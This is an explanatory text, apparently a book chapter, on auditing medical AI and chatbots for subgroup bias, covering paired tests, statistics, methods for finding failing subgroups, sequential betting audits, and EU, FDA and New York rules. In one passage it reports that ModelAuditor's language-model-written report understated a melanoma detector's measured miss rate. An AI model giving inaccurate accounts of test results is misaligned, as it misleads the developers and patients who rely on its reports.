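Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was or how bad. The users all had the full scenario in front of them but didn't know which facts to pass on.

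In another scenario, the patient had bleeding around the brain. Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of such a bleed, so the model had some reason to answer differently, though the researchers present this as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first user how the headache began, and the model's more serious failure was to give reassuring advice without asking.

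Tests without real users predicted these results poorly. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while real users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, doing better than real people on both. In scenarios where the simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing the action, real users did only 2 or 3 points better. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough.

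The participants received £2.25 to imagine symptoms they didn't have. Somebody in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them less well. All the scenarios involved fairly common conditions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit.

### Changing one detail

The Oxford study measured how well chatbots work for the public as a whole. To find out whether a model treats groups differently, an auditor can use a *paired test*, sending the same message twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex, and comparing the answers. This is easier with text than with photographs, because an auditor can edit a message but can't photograph the same person with a different skin tone.

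Omar, Soffer and colleagues varied the patient's stated identity in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. In the larger version of the study, as reported in the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

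The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to the review, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients with high incomes. The pattern appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified the differences.

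A difference between paired answers shows that the patient's description changed the chatbot's answer, but not which answer was wrong. Sending a homeless patient to hospital sooner could be the right advice, since that patient can't rest at home. If richer patients get more scans, poorer ones may be missing scans they need, or richer ones may be getting scans they don't need. To tell which, the auditor also needs a correct answer for each case.

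Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patients' messages to change how the patients wrote and what they revealed about themselves. They then asked models whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. According to MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the nine kinds of change included typing errors, gender-neutral pronouns and slang. All nine made the models 7 to 9 percent more likely to suggest managing at home.

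This result is easier to judge than the one on social labels, because a misspelt word doesn't change how much care a patient needs. It also shows how a model could disadvantage a group even if its members never mention belonging to it. If people learning English make more typing errors, more of them will get advice to stay at home.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) lets researchers compare clinicians' and models' treatment decisions when the patient's gender, the writing style or the format of the case changes, since clinicians may also respond to these details.

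Other paired tests, such as the one in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), focus on one area of medicine. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the patient's sociodemographic description and the amount of clinical detail in 100 invented cases. This can show whether a model relies more on the sociodemographic description when it has less medical information.

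A model can be robust to new data and still be biased. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning to shifted and missing data in emergency triage, but also reported bias across combinations of sex and race.

### Separating a group effect from chance

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same message can get different answers when it is sent more than once. A paired test has to separate this variation from the effect of the changed detail.

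An auditor could send each of 1,000 patient messages to a chatbot three times, twice unchanged and then once with typing errors added. Each answer would advise the patient either to see a doctor or to stay at home.

| Pair of messages | Doctor, then home | Home, then doctor | Same advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and identical copy | 72 | 68 | 860 |
| Original and copy with typing errors | 110 | 70 | 820 |

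The advice differed in 180 cases, or 18%, when there were typing errors, and in 14% of pairs of identical messages. An auditor who reported only the 18% would attribute to typing errors differences that are mostly due to chance.

Chance changes should go in both directions about equally often, as the 72 and 68 do. The typing errors moved 110 patients from "doctor" to "home" and only 70 the other way. The net effect is (110 − 70) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points towards staying at home. The margin of error is roughly

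1.96 × √(pairs that differ) / all pairs = 1.96 × √180 / 1,000,

or 2.6 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 4 points.

The detail could make a difference and still have a net effect of zero, if it pushed some patients towards the doctor and an equal number away. The auditor would notice this only by comparing the 18% with the 14%.

With a limited budget, the auditor has to choose between using more messages and repeating each one more often. If each version runs several times, the squared standard error of the net effect is about

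(variation between messages + variation between runs / runs per version) / number of messages.

In the example, the variation between runs is 0.14, the rate at which identical messages got different advice. The variation between messages is about 0.04, the difference between 0.18 and 0.14. With 1,000 messages and one run of each version, the margin of error is 2.6 points. Using 100 messages and ten runs of each version produces just as many answers but raises the margin to 4.6 points, which is too wide to detect the effect.

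The 1.7 million outputs from Omar and colleagues' test all come from 1,000 cases, so they aren't independent. Comparing 31 descriptions with a reference version at the usual 5% significance level would also produce one or two false alarms on average, even if the descriptions had no effect on the model's output. The main differences in that study remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

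### What a label leaves out

People don't usually mention their race, income or sexuality when they ask about chest pain, so when a medical note includes such a detail, a model may take it as a hint that the detail is relevant to the diagnosis. An auditor can test for this by adding a label that shouldn't matter, such as "left-handed", and checking whether it changes the advice as much as the demographic label does.

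A paired test also holds constant what people ask and how they ask it, which may be what differs most between real groups. For example, a chatbot might ignore the user's identity and give good advice in 90% of conversations where the user describes all the important symptoms, but in only 50% of the others. If 70% of people in one group describe their symptoms fully and 50% in another do, the first group gets good advice 78% of the time and the second 70%. A paired test would find no difference, because the messages it compares describe the same symptoms in the same way.

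The wording of a question can also influence the model's answer. Some people in the Oxford study asked closed questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how such framing affects answers to medical questions. If some groups ask leading questions more often, they could get worse advice even from a model that passes every test that varies the user's stated identity.

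Testing by dialect or language comes closer to real differences between users, but it is harder to keep the meaning constant. A translator may replace a vague complaint with a precise medical term, which makes the question easier. To check for this, a second translator who hasn't seen the original can translate the question back, and doctors can compare the result with the original. The auditor should also include questions that native speakers wrote themselves, since translated questions tend to keep the structure of the original.

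If a chatbot does worse in Bengali than in English, the auditor can translate the Bengali questions into English and ask them again. An improvement would suggest that the model can answer the medical questions but handles Bengali badly. If the answers are still poor, the model may have less information about the illnesses or treatments in those questions.

The right answer can also depend on where the user lives. In one conversation in the Oxford study, a chatbot gave a British participant part of a US phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency number. The study required participants to speak English, so it didn't test how well the chatbots work for people who don't.

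### Newer models and simulated patients

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and newer ones do very well on written cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of medical experts, choosing what to ask about the patient's history, ordering tests, and revising its diagnosis as results arrive.

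According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so the 304 cases don't represent the patients a hospital sees. The emergency cases are a better guide, and the gap between the system and the physicians was smaller on those cases. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists who would often handle such difficult cases.

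Tests on real hospital records are closer to medical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of emergency patients at three points, from arrival to admission. The model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). But hospital staff had already interviewed these patients and recorded the relevant details, which is the step chatbot users often get wrong.

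| Test | Source of the information | System right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, journal cases | Simulated case | 83% | 36% (physicians with references) |
| Microsoft, emergency cases | Simulated case | 80% | 47% (physicians) |
| Beth Israel | Hospital records | 67% | 55% (physicians) |
| Oxford, models alone | Full written scenario | 95% | |
| Oxford, simulated patients | GPT-4o playing a patient | 61% | |
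| Oxford, real users | Members of the public | under 35% | about 47% (control group) |

The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the cases and models differed, and naming one relevant condition is easier than finding the exact diagnosis. The exception is the three Oxford rows, which use the same scenarios and models. Their scores fell as the test came closer to real use.

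Another test suggests that models still have trouble when a case is incomplete. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports on 21 models that answered questions about 29 written cases. The models were better at the final diagnosis than at listing the possible causes, which doctors do early on, when they have less information. Overall scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, both since superseded. These scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because each is the area of a five-sided chart with one corner per skill. If the axes start at zero, a model with 80% on every skill gets only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

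A system that asks its own questions, as Microsoft's does, could recover much of what the Oxford participants left out of their messages, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the larger loss, which occurred after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Microsoft announced the plan in October 2026 without giving a start date. The comparison should show whether the system can get the information it needs from real patients. To learn whether the system improves patients' decisions, the researchers would also have to record what patients do next and include a control group that doesn't use it.

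## Searching for failing subgroups not named in advance

The audits described so far compared groups chosen beforehand, such as women or Black patients. A model can also fail on a kind of case that nobody thought to record. A hospital's archive might list every patient's age and sex but not which X-rays show a pacemaker. If the model fails on those X-rays, a breakdown by age and sex may not reveal it.

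Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They studied a model that detected collapsed lungs in the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the treatment tube that models can use as a shortcut. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC was still 0.87.

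Reading through mistakes works only if the pattern is visible and common enough to notice. A doctor can instead list the important kinds of case beforehand and label every case, as the researchers did for a model that detects hip fractures. The model caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Such a list takes a lot of work and leaves out whatever the doctor didn't think of. The labels that developers already have are often little help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always match them. Researchers have therefore built programs that search for failing groups.

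### Many groups, many false alarms

If a dataset records ten yes-or-no traits, an auditor can define 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups by requiring a yes, requiring a no or allowing either answer for each trait, not counting the full dataset. If the auditor tests 100 of these groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will show a significant gap even if the model works equally well for everyone. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

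Chance also makes the worst group look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 100 separate groups of 50 people, the lowest-scoring group will typically score about 78%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a gap counts only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.05% of the time. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 95% and 85% accuracy, the auditor needs roughly these numbers:

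| Number of tests | Level for each test | People needed in each of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 140 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 330 |
| 59,048 | 0.00008% | 580 |

The required group size grows slowly, considering how many groups the last row covers, but most combinations of traits have fewer than 580 members. If the auditor runs 100 tests with 140 people per group, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 80% to about 26%.

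A looser correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The auditor calculates a *p-value* for each group, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if no real gap exists, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests and a 5% limit, the auditor finds the last p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.0005 and reports every gap up to that point. If the tenth smallest p-value is 0.004, the auditor reports at least the first ten gaps, because the limit for the tenth is 0.005. Under the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would report only gaps with p-values at or below 0.0005. The looser rule suits a search whose findings someone will check again.

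Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used this procedure on simulated patients with 16 diseases and 15 traits, such as income and housing. Traits with larger gaps tended to have significant gaps for more diseases, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could have detected. Whether a gap is significant therefore depends partly on how many patients are in the group.

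An auditor with plenty of data can avoid most of this by searching for failing groups in one half of the data and testing the finding on the other half. The search may compare thousands of groups, but if the auditor selects only one of them, the second half needs only one test.

### Splitting the data by traits

When the data include traits, a program can search their combinations. Slice Finder, from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), works as follows:

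1. It starts with groups that share one trait, such as "male" or "has a doctorate", and compares the model's average error inside and outside each group.
2. It sets aside groups whose gap is too small to matter, and tests the others for significance, starting with the largest group.
3. It reports the groups with a significant gap and adds a second trait to all the others. It checks the resulting groups in the same way, then adds a third trait, and so on until it has found as many failing groups as the user asked for.

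Slice Finder stops subdividing a group once it finds that the group fails, because a problem with "men" is easier to understand than one with "German men aged 30". The Bonferroni correction is hard to use here because the number of tests isn't known in advance, so the program starts with an error budget of 5%. Each test that finds nothing reduces the budget, and each significant finding adds to it. The program uses much of the budget on the first groups it tests, so the budget can run out before the smaller ones are tested.

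Chung and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a model that used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its predictions were worse for men than for women, and worse for people with doctorates than for those with bachelor's degrees. An auditor who had chosen the groups beforehand might not have thought to check people with doctorates.

Slice Finder has to divide ages into brackets, and badly chosen brackets can hide a failing group. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this with a method from educational testing. Suppose a program marks school essays. FairTree sorts the essays by the writer's age and goes through them in order, keeping a running total of how far each marking error lies above or below the average error. If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If the program marks everyone under 15 too low, the total falls until age 15 and then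 climbs back, so its lowest point shows where to divide the writers.

FairTree repeats this test for every recorded trait, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of traits. It splits the data at the most significant point and then searches each part the same way. A similar running total of squared errors finds groups whose marks are erratic rather than consistently low.

Debelak tested the method on simulated sets of 500 essays in which one group's marking errors differed by a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. It detected a difference in 91% of the simulations when the group had 100 members, but in only 32% when it had 50. An older tool called SliceLine found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it falsely reported a gap in 94% of samples of 100 essays.

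FairTree also found the problem every time when the simulated program penalised only boys who wrote on one of two topics. This test is fairly easy because the penalty lowers the average mark for boys and for that topic, so FairTree can detect a difference at the first split. Some combinations produce no difference on any single trait. For example, the invented program in the face analysis section failed only darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, at equal rates. FairTree checks one trait at a time, so it would probably stop before the first split in that case, while Slice Finder would go on to test pairs of traits.

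### Grouping similar images

If nobody has recorded the relevant trait, a program can group cases by how similar they look. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with *k-means clustering*, which divides cases into a chosen number of groups around central points. They clustered the images using the numbers the collapsed-lung model computed internally for each one. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. A doctor comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed to separate the hidden groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

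Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate version with three steps:

1. A separate network, trained on images and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. It can do the same for a phrase, and the list for "a dog on grass" will resemble the lists for photographs of dogs on grass.
2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups with similar content, similar correct labels and similar predictions. One group might contain X-rays without drains in which the patient had a collapsed lung and the audited model saw none. The user decides how much weight the labels and predictions get compared with the content.
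3. The program compares each group's average list with the lists for thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase as a description.

To test Domino, the researchers created 1,235 problems, each with a known group on which the model failed. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, the description Domino ranked first was correct in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure. Because Domino missed most of the groups in this test, a search that finds no failing group is weak evidence that a model has none.

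With trained models on photographs, the audited model's own internal numbers did almost 15 percentage points worse than those from the separate network. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this is because training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation. Two images that differ only in exposure may look almost the same inside the network, even if the difference leads to errors. When a model relies on a shortcut, it represents that shortcut internally, and its own numbers worked nearly as well. This would also explain why simple clustering could find the chest drains.

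Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, ran a simplified version of Domino on a model that detects enlarged hearts in Stanford X-rays. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most of the groups Domino found but below 60% in some. When they broke the results down by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, they found no group with accuracy that low. The low-scoring groups didn't correspond to any recorded attribute, so a developer would learn that the model does poorly on these images but not what the images have in common.

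On photographs of skin lesions, the same method found a group of 738 images on which a cancer detector was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so almost all of the roughly 700 errors were false alarms. The method groups images partly by the detector's prediction, and cancer was rare in the data, so a group of images that the detector classified as malignant would have low accuracy even if they had nothing else in common. An auditor can check whether the group is unusual by comparing its accuracy with that of other images that received the same prediction.

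### Calibration in thousands of groups

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, applies the search to predicted risks. A model is multicalibrated if its predicted risks match the observed outcome rates at every level of risk, within every group in a large collection of groups.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of illness for 1,000 patients, and 200 of them fall ill, so its calibration at that level looks perfect. But 100 of these patients are women over 60, and 35 of those women fall ill, compared with 165 of the other 900 patients (18%). The model underestimates the risk for older women. Separate checks of all women and all over-60s could miss this if the model overestimates the risk for younger women and older men.

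The method alternates between searching and repairing. A program looks for a group and a risk level at which predictions and outcomes differ by more than a set tolerance. It then moves those predictions by the difference, here from 20% to 35%, and searches again. Each repair reduces the model's average squared error by

share of patients affected × (size of the correction)².

If the hospital has 10,000 patients, this repair affects 1% of them and reduces the squared error by 0.01 × 0.15², or 0.000225. The squared error can't fall below zero, so with a fixed tolerance and a minimum group size, the process has to end.

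Multicalibration covers only the groups in the family, which an auditor usually builds from recorded traits. It also covers only the outcome the model predicts. The hospital score that predicted patients' costs could be multicalibrated on cost and still give sick Black patients too low a priority.

### Simulating the next clinic

A search of test data can't find a failure that will first appear at another clinic, because the data contain no such cases. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, a tool that creates such cases by altering existing images. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asks the developer where the product being audited will run. Two copies of the language model then debate which measures to use and which of 22 alterations to apply, such as changes in brightness, blur or compression.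 ModelAuditor tests the product on the altered images, and the language model writes a report that recommends changes to training. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs about 50 cents.

The researchers told ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use a prize-winning melanoma detector with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the detector caught from 59% to 47%. According to ModelAuditor's report, the detector "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. The measured miss rate was higher, at 41% on the unaltered images and 53% after the brightness changes. Developers should therefore check the generated summary against the measured results.

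Kuhn and Buettner also retrained four kinds of network with the alterations ModelAuditor recommended, then tested them on images from a new source. They compared the results with ordinary training and with AutoAugment, a standard set of random alterations. The averages across the four networks were:

| Task | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 86% | 92% | 94% |
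| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

On the slides and X-rays, most of the gain came from altering the images at all, and tailoring the alterations added little. On the skin lesions, standard alterations worsened performance and tailored ones improved it. These results support the training advice more than the audit, because better scores after retraining don't prove that ModelAuditor correctly predicted how the original models would fail. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete.

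### Betting against the model

Checking a language model's answers can require an expert, so auditors often test only 10 to 50 cases and choose them along the way. If a chatbot gets two questions about drug doses for children wrong, an auditor will naturally ask a third. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what such an audit can prove.

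Ordinary p-values are valid only if the auditor fixed the number of cases and the method of choosing them in advance. If an auditor checks the p-value ten times at regular intervals and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. An auditor who never stops checking is certain to get one eventually. Questions picked because they looked difficult also aren't a random sample of the questions people ask, so the share of right answers doesn't estimate the chatbot's accuracy for its users.

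Zhou and colleagues instead test two opposing hypotheses:

- *The model's hypothesis* is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets a target accuracy. If the data refute it, the model fails the audit.
- *The auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will reach a failing subgroup within a set number of cases and keep sampling from failing subgroups after that. If the data refute it, the model passes this particular audit.

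Like multicalibration, the model's hypothesis covers a huge family of groups at once, but here the auditor doesn't have to name the groups or plan the sampling beforehand. In the experiments, a subgroup had to contain at least 5% of all cases. Without a minimum, a single question that the model gets wrong would count as a failing subgroup.

Taken literally, even the 5% rule is very strict, because it covers any set of cases, including one assembled from the model's mistakes. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, it can meet a 90% target in every such set only if its overall error rate is at most 0.5%. If the error rate were higher, it would be possible to select 5% of cases in which more than a tenth of the answers were wrong. In practice, an auditor can target only groups that are recognisable before the model's answers are known.

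The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the model will do badly on the next case. After each answer, the stake is multiplied by

chance of that result if accuracy is at the suspected level / chance of that result if accuracy is at the target.

With a target accuracy of 90% and a suspected accuracy of 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9 = ⅔. The model fails the audit if the stake reaches 20.

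| Case | Answer | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 4 |
| 2 | Right | 2.7 |
| 3 | Wrong | 10.7 |
| 4 | Right | 7.1 |
| 5 | Wrong | 28.4 |

Three wrong answers and two right ones are therefore enough to fail the model. If the model were 90% accurate in the group, the bet would be fair, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1. If it were more accurate, the auditor would lose money on average. No choice of groups, cases or stopping time can make a series of such bets profitable on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, the usual 5% limit on false alarms.

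The suspected level affects how quickly the test finds a failure, but it doesn't affect that guarantee. In a group where the model is 60% accurate, ten typical cases contain four wrong answers and six right ones, which multiply the stake by about 22. In a group where it is 80% accurate, two wrong answers and eight right ones multiply the stake by 0.62, so the auditor would slowly lose it even though 80% is below the target. With a suspected level of 80%, the stake would grow in this second group, but it would take about 70 cases to reach 20.

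The researchers therefore developed a version that estimates the failure rate from earlier answers and adjusts each bet to match. Another improvement helps auditors who start by looking in the wrong places. Ten right answers in a row from the system reduce the original stake to less than 2% of its starting value, which makes a later discovery hard to confirm. The auditor can instead divide the opening stake into many parts and start betting each part at a different case in the sequence, so that the parts that start later avoid the early losses.

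To pass a model, the auditor makes a similar bet in the opposite direction, that accuracy is above the target. This bet can begin only after the auditor has used the agreed number of cases for searching. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find a failure on the remaining cases. If the target is 90% and the bet is that accuracy is 98%, each right answer multiplies the stake by 1.09 and each wrong one by 0.2. The model passes when the stake reaches 20, which takes 36 right answers if it makes no mistakes and more if it does. If neither bet's stake reaches 20 before the cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

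### Experiments with the betting test

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with a target of 85% accuracy in every subgroup. They simulated four versions of the model's answers so that they knew where it was weak. All but one had a failing subgroup. The model got 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right in the worst version and 60% to 77% in the mildest failing version.

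An automated auditor chose the questions without access to their subjects. After each answer, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict where the model would go wrong, then picked the next question from the 5% with the worst predicted performance. If no such group appeared to miss the target, it chose questions where its predictions were less certain. The version with both improvements detected the most failures. An auditor with prior knowledge of the chemistry problem needed only about 15 to 25 questions.

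The researchers also audited a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes for 28 categories of information. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a target of 83%, the improved test again detected the problem more often than the other automated searches. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. This was easier because the text it used to choose cases included each category's definition.

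### When passing means something

Finding a failing subgroup proves that a model isn't robust, but when a model passes, we learn only that this auditor didn't find one with this budget. In the science experiment, auditors who divided their questions evenly between known groups, or fixed their search plan after a small pilot, often passed models that had a failing subgroup. The mathematics was correct, since the models had passed those audits, but the audits were too weak to find the failing subgroups.

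Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit certifies the whole model only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup that exists and the auditor can test enough cases. Sampling at random and learning from every answer can meet the first condition, but may require far more cases than is practical. They recommend combining expert knowledge, which helps when there are few cases, with a search that learns from the data. A good model takes longer to pass a strong audit, because a strong auditor keeps finding the model's most difficult cases.

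Auditors who write their own questions may rarely ask about children's doses, even if real users often do. A pass is then weak evidence that the system answers such questions well. If the auditors do find a failure, it may involve a group smaller than the agreed 5%.

An audit can also fail without warning. One step in Roy and colleagues' simulated audits looks for the cause of a gap by adjusting variables that might stand in for group membership. It identified the cause in all 144 controlled tests. When the researchers gave it the wrong variables, it detected none of the 48 gaps the model had caused, and nothing in its output indicated the failure. They point out that a clean result can mean there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong variables, or the group was too small.

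### When the model changes

These verdicts apply only to the version the auditor tested. An update can raise average accuracy and still harm a group. Suppose a new version corrects 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and makes 30 new ones. Overall accuracy rises by 2 points, but if 20 of the new mistakes and none of the corrections fall in a group of 60 people, that group's accuracy falls by 33 points. Slice Finder can search for such groups if the user replaces each case's error with the new version's error minus the old version's.

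When the model changes, an auditor who uses the betting test has to start again with a stake of 1, because the old bets were on the old version's answers, but can still use what they learned in the first audit about where to look. Repeated audits also give a company more chances to get a failing model approved. If a strong auditor wrongly passes a failing model 5% of the time, a company that submits 20 slightly different failing versions could have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

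A full audit can take months, so repeating it after every update may be impractical. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the company tell the auditor which kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor then estimates a fairness measure for the current model and identifies which possible replacements would leave that measure unchanged. An earlier proposal required the company to keep its predictions on the audited cases the same, which in practice prevented almost any real update.

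The main example is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a bank's model approves 30% of one group and 20% of another, an acceptable replacement also has a gap of 10 points, but it could approve different people and make more mistakes about who will repay. A replacement that narrowed the gap to 5 points would not be acceptable, even though most people would consider it fairer.

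A model's performance can also change when its users change, even if the model stays the same. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm that tracks the gap between groups over time and goes off when the accumulated change passes a threshold. The same threshold produced false alarms in some simulated populations and missed real changes in others, so a hospital can't rely on a threshold just because it worked elsewhere.

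## What the law requires auditors to test

Researchers, companies and public bodies chose to run most of the audits described so far, but some laws now require similar tests. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of system, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software.

| | EU AI Act | FDA device review | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
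| Which systems | "High-risk" ones, such as hiring software and medical devices | Medical devices that contain AI | Tools that weigh heavily in hiring or promotion |
| Whose data | People and settings like those the system will meet | Patients like those the device is for, independent of the training data | Past applicants, sometimes from other employers |
| Which groups | Those the system will be used on, with no fixed list | Relevant patient groups, such as age, sex and race | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them |
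| Which measures | The developer chooses and declares them | Depends on the device | Selection rates and their ratios |
| Who tests | Usually the developer | The manufacturer, whose results the FDA reviews | An independent auditor |
| What happens on failure | The developer may not sell the system and can be fined | The FDA can refuse permission to sell | Nothing, if the employer publishes the result |

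Of the three laws, New York's is the most specific about which groups to compare and which measures to use, and it is the only one that always requires an outside auditor. Unlike the other two, it doesn't require anyone to check whether the system works.

### The EU's AI Act

The main testing duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or recognising faces, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system, rather than the *deployer*, such as a hospital or employer that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text with the latest changes marked.

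Under Article 10, training and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people it will be used on. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. A company that sells an X-ray model to Spanish hospitals would struggle to justify testing it only on patients from Boston. Yang and colleagues' research supports this rule, as they found that a model's fairness in Boston was often a poor guide to its fairness elsewhere. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or rights, and take steps to correct them.

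The Act doesn't specify how many cases are enough. A provider could call a random sample representative because it matches the population, even if it contains too few members of a small group to show whether the system works for them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used, but the article sets no minimum score. The provider can also affect the declared accuracy by choosing what counts as a correct answer. For example, Epic could truthfully have declared its own AUC for its first sepsis model, although the Michigan researchers, who defined sepsis differently, measured a much lower one.

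Article 13 requires the instructions that come with the system to state its accuracy and robustness and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. These instructions resemble the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. For many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider must also enter the instructions in a public EU database. However, a provider could argue that the words "when appropriate" allow it to leave out a bad subgroup result.

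These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

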